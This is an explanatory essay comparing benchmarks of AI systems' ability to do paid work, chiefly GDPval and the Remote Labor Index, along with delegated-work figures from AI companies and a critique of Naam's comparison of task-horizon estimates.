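Ability profiles and correlations describe how a system's results vary across the questions researchers chose, so they cannot show how much paid work the system could do. To estimate that, researchers can sample tasks from the economy, as pollsters sample voters, and count how many the system completes to a professional standard. Two benchmarks from October 2025 used this method, and GPT-5's success rate was 39% on the tasks in GDPval but only 1.7% on the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

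### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they chose the five or so mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, using the tasks listed in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each job involves. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

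Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the product the professional made, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. The main results come from 220 of these tasks. The median one takes a professional five hours.

Other professionals from the same occupation compared the AI's product with the human one without being told which was which, although the style sometimes revealed which one the AI had made. For example, Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A comparison took more than an hour on average, and two graders agreed 71% of the time.

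Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. The paper also puts the models' share at "just over half", which doesn't match that figure. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the human experts still won most of the time. They consider the trend more informative than the level, since scores roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 models.

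Most of the work that lost a comparison was still usable. Additional experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing products and judged about 3% catastrophic (a wrong diagnosis, for example) and another 26% unfit for use. They preferred the AI's version in 23% of cases and found the rest acceptable but weaker than the human version. If those shares apply to all its losses, about four fifths of GPT-5's work was usable, though an employer might care more about the roughly 2% that was dangerous.

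Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out how much time a professional would save by letting a model try first and redoing the task if the result wasn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + reviewing time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task

The average task takes a person 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. If a person tries GPT-5 first, reviews its work, and redoes the task when the work falls short, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. So although GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a person, it would make that person only 12% faster. With these times, a model has to win about 28% of comparisons to save any time. GPT-4o won 12.5%, so it would have slowed people down.

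### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) samples finished freelance projects instead of occupations. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and removed those that didn't suit a benchmark, such as tutoring, which requires talking to the client, and local photography, which is physical. They then paid freelancers an average of $41 per project for the brief, input files and finished product of past projects. The final 240 projects, some of which came from outside Upwork, range from architecture and animation to data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost the client $200.

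An AI completes a project if its product is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judge each product by majority vote. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking criteria, but found that work could meet all of them and still fall short of professional standards.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree 95% of the time.

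The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed 2.1%. Many failures were basic. About 18% of the AI products had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes included sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts.

The models in both studies date from 2025, and current ones would surely do much better. Comparing the two benchmarks is still useful because GPT-5 was tested on both, so a difference in models can't explain the gap between its scores.

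### Why the same model got 39% and 1.7%

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | high-wage digital occupations | freelance projects |
| Median time for a person | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Judges | experts in the occupation | trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Average time per judgement | over an hour | 11 minutes |
| GPT-5's success rate | 39% | 1.7% |

Longer projects explain only part of the gap. On the curve that METR fitted to GPT-5's results, lengthening a task from 5 hours to 11.5 roughly halves the odds of success, which would reduce a 39% success rate to about 24%.

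The standard of success probably explains little, because both benchmarks compare the AI's product with a professional's.

The kind of work matters more. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. Their own projects include much more design, audio and video. To do these well, an agent has to look at or listen to what it has made and fix the mistakes, which the agents of 2025 did badly. GPT-5 did better using typed commands than operating a computer by looking at the screen.

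The freelance projects are also complete jobs, which gives an agent more chances to fail.

### Ten necessary steps

Suppose a job has ten necessary steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing the job is

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

To finish 95% of such jobs, the system would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time. If a reviewer caught and fixed half the errors at each step, the system would finish about 78% of the jobs.

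The errors may not be independent, so the share of jobs the system finishes could be anywhere from half, if no job has more than one error, to 95%, if the system fails every step of 5% of jobs and no steps of the others.

The same calculation could produce both of GPT-5's scores. A system that gets each step right two thirds of the time would finish 44% of two-step tasks and 1.7% of ten-step projects. Nobody has counted the steps in either benchmark, so this is only an illustration. But if researchers cut jobs into short tasks and test each one separately, a system can look much closer to replacing a worker than it is.

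### What a share of work means

The share of work that AI can do also depends on how researchers count it. Here is an imaginary office with five tasks.

| Task | Hours per week | Hourly wage | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer routine email | 5 | $20 | yes |
| Update spreadsheets | 3 | $20 | yes |
| Format reports | 2 | $20 | yes |
| Visit suppliers | 15 | $60 | no |
| Negotiate contracts | 15 | $60 | no |

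AI can do three of the five tasks, or 60%, but those tasks account for 25% of the hours and 10% of the wages. If someone splits the email task into sorting, answering and filing, AI can do five of seven tasks, or 71%, but the shares of hours and wages stay the same.

The weights also affect real rankings. On the Remote Labor Index, Grok 4 completed more projects than GPT-5, but the projects GPT-5 completed were worth more in total ($1,180 versus $858). Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the available money.

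GDPval gives every occupation the same number of tasks, however many people work in it. Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated a dollar value for each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median wage. These values range from about $13 to $4,114 in the 220-task set, so weighting tasks by value could change the results a lot.

A bigger problem is the work that isn't in the sample. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 of the 831 occupations in their wage data. They left out physical tasks and tasks that depend on conversations, proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Even in an occupation that qualified, up to 40% of the tasks might not be digital. If 40% weren't, a system that could do half the digital tasks and none of the others could do only 30% of the total.

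AI would probably do worse on most of the missing work. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. But leaving work out can also lower a score. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming because their evaluators couldn't easily inspect it on a web page, and programming is among the things AI does best.

Writing tasks up in detail for a test also makes them easier. GDPval's requests explain where to find the data and what the product should look like. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, because it struggled to work out the missing context.

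ShellBench, a benchmark that the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, deliberately keeps this difficulty. Its 100 everyday tasks have short requests and realistic clutter, such as emails, receipts and calendar exports. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents built on the leading models fail to fully complete four tasks in ten on average. That doesn't mean they can do 60% of everyday office work. The foundation's chief architect said the designers wanted tasks that gave "good signals" about the models' performance, and a task that every model can do gives no such signal, however common it is in offices.

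### Delegated work inside AI companies

AI companies can avoid some of these problems by recording what happens when their own staff give work to agents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published figures from such records, but each counts something different.

| Company and month | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46% | delegated research tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished without help |
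| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | about 12% | code changes that didn't need a person to steer or contribute |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | 26% | AI research and development work that Claude led under supervision |

Google DeepMind instead reported the share of changes that still needed a person, which was 88%. The Anthropic figure comes from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which defines "leading" as doing most of a task from a broad instruction. Anthropic weights the tasks by how long people would need to do them, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The figure was under 1% in February.

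The table can't show which company's agents are best because OpenAI counts only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Google DeepMind counts code changes in general. If OpenAI's researchers delegated 30% of their tasks and agents finished 46% of those unaided, agents would have done only about 14% of all the tasks without human help, which is close to Google DeepMind's figure.

OpenAI's rate has doubled since March, but EconoTimes notes the company's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% even if the agents did not improve.

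However, the available evidence suggests that people have been delegating harder work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI found a similar shift among its own researchers. If tasks of the same length also became harder, the reported rise understates the agents' progress.

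The grading also adds uncertainty. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. If a fifth of the outcomes were unclear and all of those were failures, a reported success rate of 46% would really be about 37%. The company updated its method for the November figures.

OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable even though they often fail. In October, the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at customer prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. These figures don't measure the breadth of the agents' work. OpenAI's September report sorted that work into phases of AI research, using a list from Epoch AI that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. The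 agents did more of every kind of work than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output.

### Testing Naam's comparison

Naam takes the 33-fold gap at OpenAI and the 41-fold gap at Google as evidence that the best-known forecasts of AI progress are badly wrong. Both gaps are for tasks that AI can do with 80% success, and he projected the longer horizons from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of rapid progress, gives ratios of 111 and 114. He attributes this to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a program can mark, and he credits METR with recognising the problem and working on it.

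Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. Naam's projection for the best models on 1 September is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure. But METR's November measurements put the best models' horizon at about a working week for 50% success. If their success rates fall with task length as GPT-5's did, their horizon for 80% success is only about 7 hours. Naam's projection is nearly four times that. But 7 hours is still about 27 times the roughly 16 minutes implied by OpenAI's October figures, so most of the gap remains.

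The ratio also depends on the success rate. At 50%, OpenAI's figures imply a horizon of a little over two hours, and METR's longest horizon is less than 20 times that.

Impossible tasks, an issue Naam's critics have raised, could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. METR's tasks are meant to be solvable, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed or to find an effect that doesn't exist. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, this would make the 80% horizon about 5.5 times shorter. If more than 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. A limit like this could also explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown so slowly while its success rates on longer tasks have risen a lot.

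The standards of success differ too. In OpenAI's November figures, a task doesn't count as a success if a person had to step in, even if the help was minor and the work turned out well. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. Agents finished 35% of such tasks alone in October. If the share involving intervention was still the same, they finished more than 70% in total, with or without help. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who already knows the code. If so, the same task would look longer on METR's scale.

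These differences could plausibly account for most of the 33-fold gap, but nobody has measured how much each one contributes. Naam is right that METR's hours are a poor guide to how much real work a company can hand over to AI. His comparison is weaker evidence against the rate of improvement shown in METR's chart, because a constant difference in standards would change the horizons without changing their doubling time.

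A company could test this by giving agents a random sample of its researchers' tasks, including ones nobody would normally delegate. It could have other researchers attempt the same tasks under the same rules, which would show how many are impossible and how long the rest take.
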